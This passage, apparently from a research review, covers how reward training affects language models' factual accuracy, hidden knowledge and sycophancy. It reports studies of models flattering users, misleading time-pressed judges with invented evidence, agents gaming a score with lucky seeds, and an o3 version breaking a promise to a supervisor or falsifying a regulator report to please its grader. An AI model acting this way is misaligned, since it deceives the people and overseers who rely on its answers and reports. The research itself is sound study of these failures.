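Rewarding only supported reasoning increased wrong answers. Adding that reward to the answer reward lowered the rate of wrong answers on SimpleQA by another 3 percentage points, but the rate on a Chinese version of the test rose from 41% to 58%. When a refusal was penalized as much as a wrong answer, the formula's threshold for answering was zero, so guessing always had a higher expected reward than refusing. The model was cautious early in that run, then refused less and guessed more.

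If a refusal earned as much as a right answer, the policy could get the maximum reward by never answering. Intermediate credit for refusing sets a confidence threshold for answering, but this works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is right only half the time when it is 90% confident will still answer too often.

#### Mistakes by the checker

The rule also assumes that the checker is right. Suppose it gives the wrong verdict with probability e, whether the answer is true or false. The policy then earns a point with probability p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, and this has to exceed t. Rearranging, answering pays only when

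p > (t − e)/(1 − 2e)

At t = 0.75, a checker that is wrong 10% of the time raises the confidence threshold for answering to 81%. One that is wrong 25% of the time raises it to 100%, so the policy can't gain by answering even when it is certain. Without an accurate checker, a strict penalty will therefore teach the model to refuse questions it could have answered.

According to *DecomposeRL* (2026), small fact-checking models that give a single verdict are fast and accurate on short claims, but fall well behind frontier models on claims that take several steps or a lot of evidence to check. The small models also give the user nothing to inspect. *DecomposeRL* instead trains a model to break a claim into questions whose answers lead to the verdict.

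*OpenFC* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a fact-checker that searches for its own evidence. A reward based only on the verdict would be the same for a lucky guess as for a careful search, so *OpenFC* adds a bonus of up to 0.15 for searching efficiently. Because this bonus could encourage the checker to stop too soon, the checker receives it only if it has made more than a minimum number of searches and page visits.

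## When the judges know less than the model

For many questions, labellers have no source to check against and no known right answer, so the reward model learns what they believe. Their false beliefs are rarely random, because a popular misconception leads many labellers to make the same mistake on the same question. A reward model trained on their choices can favour a convincing falsehood even if every labeller was careful and the policy could have given the right answer.

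### How a shared mistake becomes a reward

Suppose a question has two answers, one true and one repeating a common misconception, and 60% of labellers prefer the misconception. If d is the misconception's score minus the true answer's score, the reward model's average loss on this pair is

−0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d)

The loss is smallest when σ(d) = 0.6, which gives

d = log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

in favour of the error. By its own standard the reward model has done nothing wrong, because it predicts the labellers' choices as well as anything could. More labels would only pin down the 0.41 more precisely. Majority voting, which brought Stiennon and colleagues' labels closer to the researchers' own judgements, would make matters worse here. If five people judge each pair and the majority's choice becomes the label, the misconception wins 68% of the time and the gap grows to 0.77.

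Reinforcement learning amplifies even a small reward gap, such as d ≈ 0.41. Suppose the base model gives the true answer 80% of the time and the misconception 20%. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the misconception by e^(d/β), or about 58, which reduces the true answer's share to 6%. The base model was more accurate than the judges, 40% of whom preferred the true answer, but the resulting policy is far less accurate than they are.

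This calculation treats the question in isolation, but a real reward model uses the same weights for every question. If labellers prefer the true answer on most other questions, a reward model with enough knowledge might learn to score true answers higher in general, including on this question. It might instead learn to predict what people believe, which fits the labels better. We can't tell from the algebra which of these happens.

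### Agreeing with the user

When labellers don't know the answer, they may favour a reply that agrees with the user. Training on such choices can produce sycophancy, in which a model gives answers that please people at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants often dropped correct answers when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

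To find out whether human preferences encouraged this, the team took 15,000 pairs of replies from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful, empathetic or assertive they were, and the team used a simple statistical model to predict the labeller's choice from those features. The model predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, although no feature changed the probability that a reply was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Labellers also favoured truthful replies, and the two preferences conflict only when the user is wrong.

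Sharma and colleagues tested that conflict with 266 misconceptions. A user stated each misconception and asked for a comment, and the reward model used in training Claude 2 scored possible replies. A reply that agreed with the user scored higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time.

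The test was severe because the researchers had picked each agreeing reply from 4,096 samples for its high score on a related reward model. The hardest misconceptions were also the ones Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, so a lack of knowledge may explain part of the 45%. Similarly, crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. None of them was the user in the conversation, so the agreeing replies must have persuaded them rather than flattered them.

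A better judge would have picked far fewer sycophantic replies. The team sampled 4,096 replies to each misconception from a model instructed to be sycophantic, then had a judge pick one. On the hardest misconceptions, a perfect judge still picked a sycophantic reply about 25% of the time, presumably because none of the replies was truthful. The Claude 2 reward model picked one about 75% of the time, so it missed a truthful reply in roughly two thirds of the cases where a perfect judge found one.

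Even so, choosing replies with this reward model reduced sycophancy in that test. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training must have caused some of its sycophancy. The reward model also became less sycophantic when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the conversation it was scoring. Its weights hadn't changed, so its ordinary scores can't have fully reflected which answers it could recognise as true.

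*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) suggests that the preference data is a weaker cause than these results imply. It examined three sets of human comparisons, including the one Bai and colleagues collected, and considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but in many pairs the two replies were equally validating, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Rewarding agreement with a correct claim does not harm accuracy, so counting all agreeing replies overstates the problem.

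### Convincing people who are short of time

An answer can also mislead people without agreeing with anything they believe. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether reward training makes wrong answers more convincing in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. People earned more for correct judgements.

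The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on chatbot users' general preferences. The reward for programs depended only on whether they passed the two easiest tests, which imitated how the students checked them. The table shows the results before and after training.

| | Wrong answers people accepted | All judgements that were wrong | Change in approval |
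|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

People approved more of the model's answers after it was trained, but the answers were barely more likely to be correct. With the first reward model, people's judgments were less accurate than random guessing. They didn't put in less effort. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests people thought to try.

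These figures are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended task. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. In a version posted on LessWrong, they add that they don't dispute the general idea that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

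They criticize the training, so the human tests may still show that people accept well-argued wrong answers when time is short. But the tests no longer show that ordinary reward training makes a model produce more such answers. Experiments with model judges, such as Wang's on school mathematics, are better evidence for that.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Researchers can't yet test how people would judge a model that knows far more than they do, but they can use a small model in place of the people. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI researchers trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. If the larger model only imitated the small one, it would do no better than the small one. It might instead infer the task from the labels and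 use its own knowledge to do it.

The measure of success is the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy the large model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 62% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 10% of the gap.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. On 22 language tasks with definite answers, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. With the weakest supervisor they recovered about 25%, which rose to nearly 80% when the researchers added a loss term that reinforced the student's own confident predictions. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the supervisor was only a little weaker, and almost nothing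 with the weakest supervisors.

The third task was to predict the human preferences used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Students typically recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. Training in stages, with each model labelling data for a slightly larger one, helped on the chess task but not on this one.

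#### Why so little of the gap closed

Burns and colleagues list the poor reward-modelling result among their open questions, but their experiments offer some clues. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy rose at first and then fell within a single pass through the data, as the student began to copy the supervisor's errors. That explains only part of the shortfall, because stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered only about 5 percentage points more.

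Training the student first on the conversations and replies, without labels showing which replies people had preferred, helped more. This recovered another 10 to 20 percentage points of the gap, and 30% to 40% in total when combined with stopping at the ideal moment. Finding that moment takes correct labels, so a developer who lacks them couldn't count on reaching the higher figure. The researchers had expected this extra training to work because a weak label can more easily bring out a concept that is already prominent in the model. Pretraining probably makes "this review is positive" a much clearer concept than "people would prefer this reply". Some preferences are also matters of taste, which a student can't infer from its knowledge of the world.

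In this task the correct labels were human preferences, so a student that closed the whole gap would predict people's choices very well, including those based on misconceptions. The better results on tasks with definite answers are more relevant to judging facts.

These results may still be too optimistic. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, but pretraining probably taught them little about how a smaller model goes wrong, while it included vast amounts of text by mistaken people. A reward model trained on human labels could therefore easily learn the concept of "what people would say", which favours the misconception in the two-answer example. Pretraining text also contains good human answers to many of the test questions, so that knowledge may have been easier to bring out than knowledge no person has written down.

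#### Later attempts

Newer experiments have recovered much more of the gap on some datasets. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined whether such gains last when the data changes. They used models with 1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters to supervise 8-billion-parameter reward models, then tested the students on comparisons from other sources. One student recovered 1,537.5% of the gap on the dataset it had trained on. Such a large figure can occur when the supervisor is already almost as good as the ceiling, because the formula then divides by nearly zero. On another harmlessness dataset, the same student did slightly worse than its supervisor.

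To remedy this, the researchers penalised the student when its internal representations drifted too far from those of the pretrained model. In one case this raised the student's lead over its supervisor on unfamiliar data from 0.6 to 4.4 points. The method was best or joint best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but in one of the others the student was 2.6 points behind its supervisor.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Anthropic researchers Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents. The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on chat preferences. Nine Claude agents working in parallel recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming.

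The result is impressive but hard to interpret, because the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked for scoring on the test data, and some gamed the score by picking lucky random seeds. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, accuracy rose by half a point, which could be noise. They suspect they didn't draw out the model's judgements well enough, and they tried only one simple way of asking for them.

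#### Leaving the judges out

If weak labels serve only to point at a concept the model already has, it may be possible to do without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, let a base model label its own training data. Their algorithm searches for the set of labels with the highest value of

α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions)

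The first term is high when the model can predict each label yᵢ from the rest, which suggests that the labels all express one idea. The second rules out easy but useless solutions, such as labelling everything true, since two different answers to the same sum, for example, can't both be right.

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on its own labels classified answers to TruthfulQA questions as true or false with 90.9% accuracy, compared with 92.0% after training on the correct labels. The gap was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model. Since TruthfulQA questions target popular misconceptions, the concept the algorithm found must have been much closer to "true" than to "widely believed". But the benchmark dates from 2021, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it was in Llama's pretraining data. On a set of chatbot comparisons, the model's own labels gave 68.0% accuracy, compared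 with 65.5% for crowdworkers' labels.

The team also trained a reward model for Claude Sonnet 4 in this way and used it for reinforcement learning. The resulting assistant did about as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and programming. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, which may itself be inaccurate.

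The method can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance. People therefore still have to check that the model is using the concept they meant.

### Helping the judges

The more obvious response to weak judges is to find better ones or help the existing ones. Four approaches have some supporting evidence, although its quality varies a great deal.

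More time alone can make people's judgements much more accurate. In the passage-reading task, people with three minutes got about 40% of their judgements wrong even before the disputed training, while the correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Careful labels also seem to have helped Claude Sonnet 4 with mathematics and programming, where the assistant trained on them did better than the one trained without human labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's labels were especially good there. But better labellers can't help with differences that no labeller can see. When asked which of two blog posts a man had written, people were right 60% of the time, while a model trained on its own labels was right 80% of the time.

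**Critiques written by a model.** A strong model may point out an error that the judge would have missed. One method that Wen, Qiu and colleagues tuned by hand used reinforcement learning to train the student to write critiques for its weaker supervisor. Their best hand-tuned method recovered 23% of the gap on chat preferences, so critiques recovered at most that much. The supervisor, with half a billion parameters, may have been too weak to follow a good critique, so people might benefit more.

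In **debate**, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them, in the hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that the approach makes policies less likely to exploit their reward when an AI provides the feedback. This benefit for model judges doesn't tell us how close debate can bring a non-expert person to an expert's accuracy. Wen, Zhong and colleagues point out that most research on assisted judging, including critiques and debate, has not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones judges need the most help with.

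Developers can train a reward model on questions with known answers and hope that it also prefers true answers to other questions. This works well when the other questions are similar. With 2,560 correctly labelled examples from TruthfulQA, the Llama model reached 92.0% on examples it hadn't trained on, compared with 81.9% when GPT-4o supplied the labels. It is much less certain to work on different kinds of question. The reward models that Le and colleagues tested often lost their advantage on new preference data, and Chen and colleagues found that models trained to reason about mathematics and code had become less accurate about facts.

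### When the policy learns about its grader

Known answers remove labellers' mistakes from the reward, but a policy can still learn to produce whatever it predicts the grader will reward. This is hard to detect, because such a policy behaves the same as one that has learned to do the task whenever the grader rewards correct answers.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, according to which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of programs in which the two copies used the first style, the grader's influence is

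log(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − log(p₂/(1 − p₂))

A positive value means the model followed the grader's preference. The documents described what the grader and users liked but not how any model behaved, so the model could not simply copy behavior from them.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 programming tests, later versions sided more with the grader when the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The results changed comparatively little during training when the documents set any two of those three against each other, so later versions had not just become more responsive to invented documents in general.

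Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

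The grader's influence, calculated with the formula above, grew from about 0.7 to about 4.2. In one example, the late version recalled that OpenAI's leadership considered a broken promise a serious failure, reasoned that its answers were usually graded on whether the tests passed, and broke the promise. A similar change appeared in a second test, where the model could falsify a report to regulators.

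All of this evidence comes from a single training run, and most of it from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues caution that other runs could differ, and they did not test factual questions or human labellers. If the same tendency extends to those, judges' mistakes could do harm well beyond the questions they misjudged. A policy that has learned to predict its judges' beliefs could tell them a popular misconception even if it was never rewarded for repeating it.

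## Measuring knowledge that a model does not state

A model can give a wrong answer about something it has learned. It may be imitating a writer who would get the question wrong, sampling may have picked an unlikely word, or the question may look too different from the text that contained the fact. Researchers therefore need evidence beyond a wrong answer to tell whether the knowledge is missing.

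### The dispute over GPT-3's medical knowledge

People who discussed GPT-3's health advice in 2021 disagreed about how much medical knowledge it had. Some thought it had a great deal that nobody knew how to make it apply. On this view, the model infers roughly what is true and then writes what a particular kind of person would say about it. For example, it might continue a forum post as if the writer had diabetes, describing symptoms that fit but having the writer blame them on something else. If so, better training could get the model to state the diagnosis.

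Others thought GPT-3 might have learned many plausible medical statements, some true and some false, without learning which were which. In that case, training could not bring out that knowledge, and someone who knew medicine would have to filter the model's answers.

One intermediate possibility was that GPT-3 had learned simple patterns from forum posts, such as which patients get which side effects from a drug, without having any general way to separate truth from error.

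Nobody in the discussion had a measurement that could show which of the two main views was right, but the views lead to different predictions. If a model internally separates true from false, some score computed from it should rank true answers above false ones, even on questions the model answers falsely.

### Larger models and popular misconceptions

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, tested GPT-3 at four sizes on their 817 questions about popular misconceptions. People judged the answers.

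| GPT-3 | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3B | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7B | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175B | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

The largest model was the least truthful, but the last column did not fall in the same way because many of the smallest model's true answers were uninformative. As the models grew, they gave fewer of these empty answers and more misconceptions. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered "You smash a mirror," while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

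The choice of questions partly explains why larger models scored lower, because Lin and colleagues had dropped many that the 175-billion-parameter model got right. But on the 380 questions they had not filtered in this way, that model's average truth score (0.28) was still below the smallest model's (0.38). *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on Gopher, notes that other model families showed the same pattern. When Lin and colleagues changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. So the larger models could handle the form of the questions, and had probably learned the misconceptions more thoroughly.

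A prompt that encouraged truthfulness raised the largest model's share of true answers from 20.4% to 58.1%. Most of the gain came from cautious answers that were true but uninformative, since the share that were both true and informative rose only to 21.4%. The model may have contained the right answers, but this prompt did little to elicit them. Lin and colleagues thought it would be hard to decide systematically whether a model "knows" an answer it doesn't give.

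### Models judging their own answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that the format of the question mattered a great deal. In the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the model scored each answer without seeing the alternatives. When they showed models of up to 52 billion parameters the possible answers to each question, labelled with letters, larger models no longer did worse than smaller ones.

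Models also judged their own answers. After answering a question, the model was shown its answer in a new prompt that asked whether it was (A) true or (B) false. The probability it gave to (A) is called P(True). Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) usually stayed close to 50%. With examples, it separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, and answers the 52-billion-parameter model rated above 50% were much more likely to be correct than its answers in general. This advantage grew with model size, which suggests that the ability to check answers was improving faster than the ability to produce them.

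In another experiment, the researchers trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. After training on trivia, the largest model gave a higher score to a question it could answer than to one it couldn't about 86% of the time. On a story-completion task, this fell to 61%, compared with 85% when the training had included that task. The model might have learned which questions are hard for any model rather than which ones it could answer itself, but models predicted their own success slightly better than that of a similar model trained on different text.

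### Knowledge as a ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the idea of checking answers into a definition of knowledge. A model knows a fact to the extent that it ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. For a question q and a score S(q, a) that the model provides for each answer a,

K = (pairs where the correct answer has the higher S) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

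If K is 1, the score ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one. Random scores would give about 0.5.

K depends on the score used. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities. An internal score can also use hidden states, the lists of a few thousand numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. The model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

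The researchers compared three external scores with one internal score. The external ones were the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and P(True). The internal score came from a linear probe, which calculates

σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state after the model has read the question and the answer, and σ is the logistic function. Training sets only the weights w and the constant b. This is much like a reward model whose final layer is the only part that learns, with labels that record whether an answer is correct instead of whether somebody preferred it.

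One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. Volvo Buses makes this bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table shows how Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, scored six answers.

| Answer | Probability | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
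| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. When answers are ranked by probability, "Volvo" ranks above three of the incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so K is 3/8. P(True) gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, and a tie doesn't count as correct. The probe orders all eight pairs correctly, even though it scores the best answer below one half. K depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be perfect even when a yes-or-no judgment based on the same scores would be wrong.

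### How much the models left unsaid

The full study tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and Gemma 2. It used roughly 1,700 questions about who married someone, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which record label represented a musician. Each question has a single answer that is hard to guess. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers per question from each model, and another language model compared each answer with the right one. If none of the samples was right, the researchers added the right answer to them.

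The probe gave a higher average K than any external score for every model and every type of question. The average gap was 40% of the best external score, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best external score, so all three models were better at checking an answer than at producing one.

For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. The figure fell to 7.2% when the model also had to give the right answer a probability below 1%. An answer with a probability of 0.3% has only a 5% chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples, so most of these answers must be rarer than that. Reward training that samples a few answers per question would hardly ever produce one of them to reinforce.

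The gap in K is much larger than the gain in correct answers, since ranking more pairs correctly doesn't help much if a wrong answer still scores highest. When each model chose the most likely token at every step, it answered 21.2% of questions correctly on average. Choosing the sample the probe scored highest out of 1,000 raised the average to 23.7%, and adding the right answer to the list when it was missing raised it to 32.0%. Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained only one percentage point from choosing among its own samples.

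### Does the probe add knowledge of its own?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so some of the knowledge it appears to find in a model might come from its own training. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on 2,000 questions and removed any that also appeared in the test. For questions about marriage, they also made sure that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question, since learning one spouse's name would reveal the other's. The probe's few thousand weights therefore can't contain the answers to the marriage questions in the test. The probe also did almost as well with 1,000 training questions as with 2,000, which would be surprising if it relied on facts learned from those questions.

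The probe could also have learned to detect whether the model knew the subject, rather than whether an answer was right. To avoid this, the researchers trained the probe mostly on questions that the model could answer, each with one right and one wrong answer.

Removing knowledge from the model is another way to test the objection that the method supplies the answers itself. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, used hidden states to pick the correct option in multiple-choice questions that models had been told to answer wrongly. The method picked correctly 70% to 87% of the time across eight models, compared with 25% for guessing. After training designed to erase the knowledge, the success rate fell to the level for questions whose answers the model had never known. If the method had supplied the answers itself, it should have kept working.

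A probe could still rely on superficial features of the answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had models write conclusions to logical arguments and trained probes to predict which were correct. Ten simple features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did, because most incorrect conclusions were fragments. The answers in *Inside-Out* were nearly all short names, which provide fewer such clues, but Gekhman and colleagues did not test how well simple text features alone predicted correctness.

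A probe may detect how difficult a question is instead of anything particular to the model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, used a model's hidden states after it had read only the question to predict whether it would answer correctly. Another model's hidden states usually predicted this about as well. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, which could hide any difference. Where only one model was right, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics.

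Differences in question difficulty can't explain the results of *Inside-Out*, because K compares answers to the same question. But another model's hidden states might have ranked those answers just as well. In that case, part of the gap would reflect what language models generally learn about the answers.

Probes also have limits when a model has learned something false. According to Ashuach and colleagues, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that hidden states look the same whether a model recalls a false association or a true one. This finding fits the more pessimistic view of GPT-3's medical knowledge, at least for errors that the model has learned as firmly as facts.

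### When the problem is only a threshold

Villuri and colleagues' main criticism is that much of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already visible in a model's output probabilities. They asked Qwen3 models whether each of 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from a list of premises. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered "yes" every time, so it was right half the time.

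The model always said "yes" because its margin, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", was always above zero. But the margin was higher for a valid conclusion than for an invalid one 88.7% of the time. A probe on the hidden states got 96.4%. If a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.5 and an invalid one has 2.5, for example, the model accepts both, but a threshold of 3 would separate them. Fitting a single threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81% on arguments with a logical structure that the researchers had not used to fit the threshold. Putting four solved examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly by centring the margins on zero.

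The probe's advantage over the margin shrank from 7.6 percentage points to 0.8 in the 8-billion-parameter model. At least on this task, researchers with access to the output probabilities would gain little from examining a larger model's internals.

The threshold can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, though. Adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change the order of the answers, so it doesn't change K. Gekhman and colleagues had also already compared the probe with output scores such as P(True). The difference between the two studies probably comes from the tasks. Villuri and colleagues gave the model everything it needed in the prompt, while Gekhman and colleagues asked for obscure facts that it had to recall. Neither study tested models larger than 9 billion parameters.

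### Facts that depend on how one asks

Developers of the strongest models rarely let outsiders see hidden states. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using only the models' answers. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question. They counted it as known if the model could usually answer four questions without the passage. Two asked for the fact in its original direction, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two in reverse, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

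The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall 26% to 34%. The share of facts that Google's Gemma 3 models did not encode fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while failures to recall encoded facts became more common. Size seems to have helped the models store facts more than it helped them use those facts.

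The definitions exaggerate the gap between what a model encodes and what it knows. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would be counted as encoding 99% of facts and knowing only 66%, which is close to the reported figures. But the failures weren't random, since models had more trouble recalling obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from popular pages and 94.5% of those from obscure ones, but directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from popular pages and only 63.3% of those from obscure ones. Models also did worse on reversed questions, but not when given a list of answers to choose from.

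When allowed to reason before answering, models built for reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they had not known directly, compared with at most 20% of facts that were not encoded. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) also found that reasoning lets models answer simple factual questions that they could almost never answer otherwise. It gives two explanations: the extra tokens allow more computation whatever they contain, and writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve.

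The prompts in *Inside-Out* asked only for the answer, so some of the answers missing from 1,000 samples might have appeared if the models had reasoned first. Calderon and colleagues suggest that models may often be able to state apparently hidden knowledge in the right context. A model still wouldn't state this knowledge in an ordinary answer, but researchers could elicit it without a probe.

### The gap after ordinary post-training

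*Inside-Out* tested three instruction-tuned models, which are trained to answer questions helpfully. The models had a gap between the knowledge they encoded and the answers they generated, even after this ordinary post-training. Gekhman and colleagues chose instruction-tuned versions because they are the ones people use. They did not test the base models, so their results can't show whether the training narrowed or widened the gap.

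Villuri and colleagues tested two base models. The 0.6-billion-parameter model already answered "yes" to almost everything, so preference training can't have created that bias. The 4-billion-parameter model didn't have this bias and got 91.4% right.

Reward training can also distort a model's confidence without destroying the information behind it. Kadavath and colleagues found that a reward-trained model's probabilities poorly matched how often it was right. Dividing its output scores by 2.5 before turning them into probabilities largely fixed this on three sets of questions. Dividing the scores makes the model less confident but can't change which option it ranks first.

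## Whether reward training brings out unstated knowledge

Whether reward training brings out a fact depends on how likely the model already was to state it and on whether the judges prefer it. Suppose a model would answer a question correctly 2% of the time, and the right answer's reward is 4β higher than that of every alternative. The formula for the ideal policy multiplies that answer's odds by e⁴, or about 55, which raises its probability from 2% to about 53%. With the same multiplier, an answer that starts at one in a million still appears only about once in 18,000 attempts. If the judges prefer the alternatives by 4β instead, the 2% answer falls to 0.04%.

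In theory, a weaker KL penalty helps with very rare answers. If a right answer gets 1 point and β is 0.001, its advantage is 1,000 times β, enough to make almost any answer near certain. But training can only reinforce an answer after the policy has produced it. If training draws 40 samples for a question, an answer with a 2% probability has a 55% chance of appearing at least once, while a one-in-a-million answer has a 0.004% chance.

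The formula also applies only to questions whose answers are rewarded. Someone who wants medical advice from a model will mostly ask questions that nobody has graded, so the important test is whether rewarding answers to some questions helps a model recall other facts.

### Rewarding correct answers

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, ran this test with closed-book questions. They prompted three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to reply with a single name or phrase, without written reasoning. A 72-billion-parameter model compared each reply with the known answer and scored it 1 if right and 0 if wrong, so the reward did not depend on anyone's preferences. The team trained with GRPO on up to 10,000 questions, with β at 0.001. They removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question, so memorising the training answers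 could not raise the test score.

For comparison, the team tried three other methods on the same questions. Supervised fine-tuning imitated the known answers. DPO learned from pairs that set each known answer against the model's own most common mistake. Rejection fine-tuning repeatedly sampled answers from the latest version of the model and trained it to imitate the right ones. The table shows the share of test questions that Llama 3.1 8B got right. (PopQA asks about people, places and works, many of them obscure.)

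| Training | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 63.5% | 23.5% | 5.4% |
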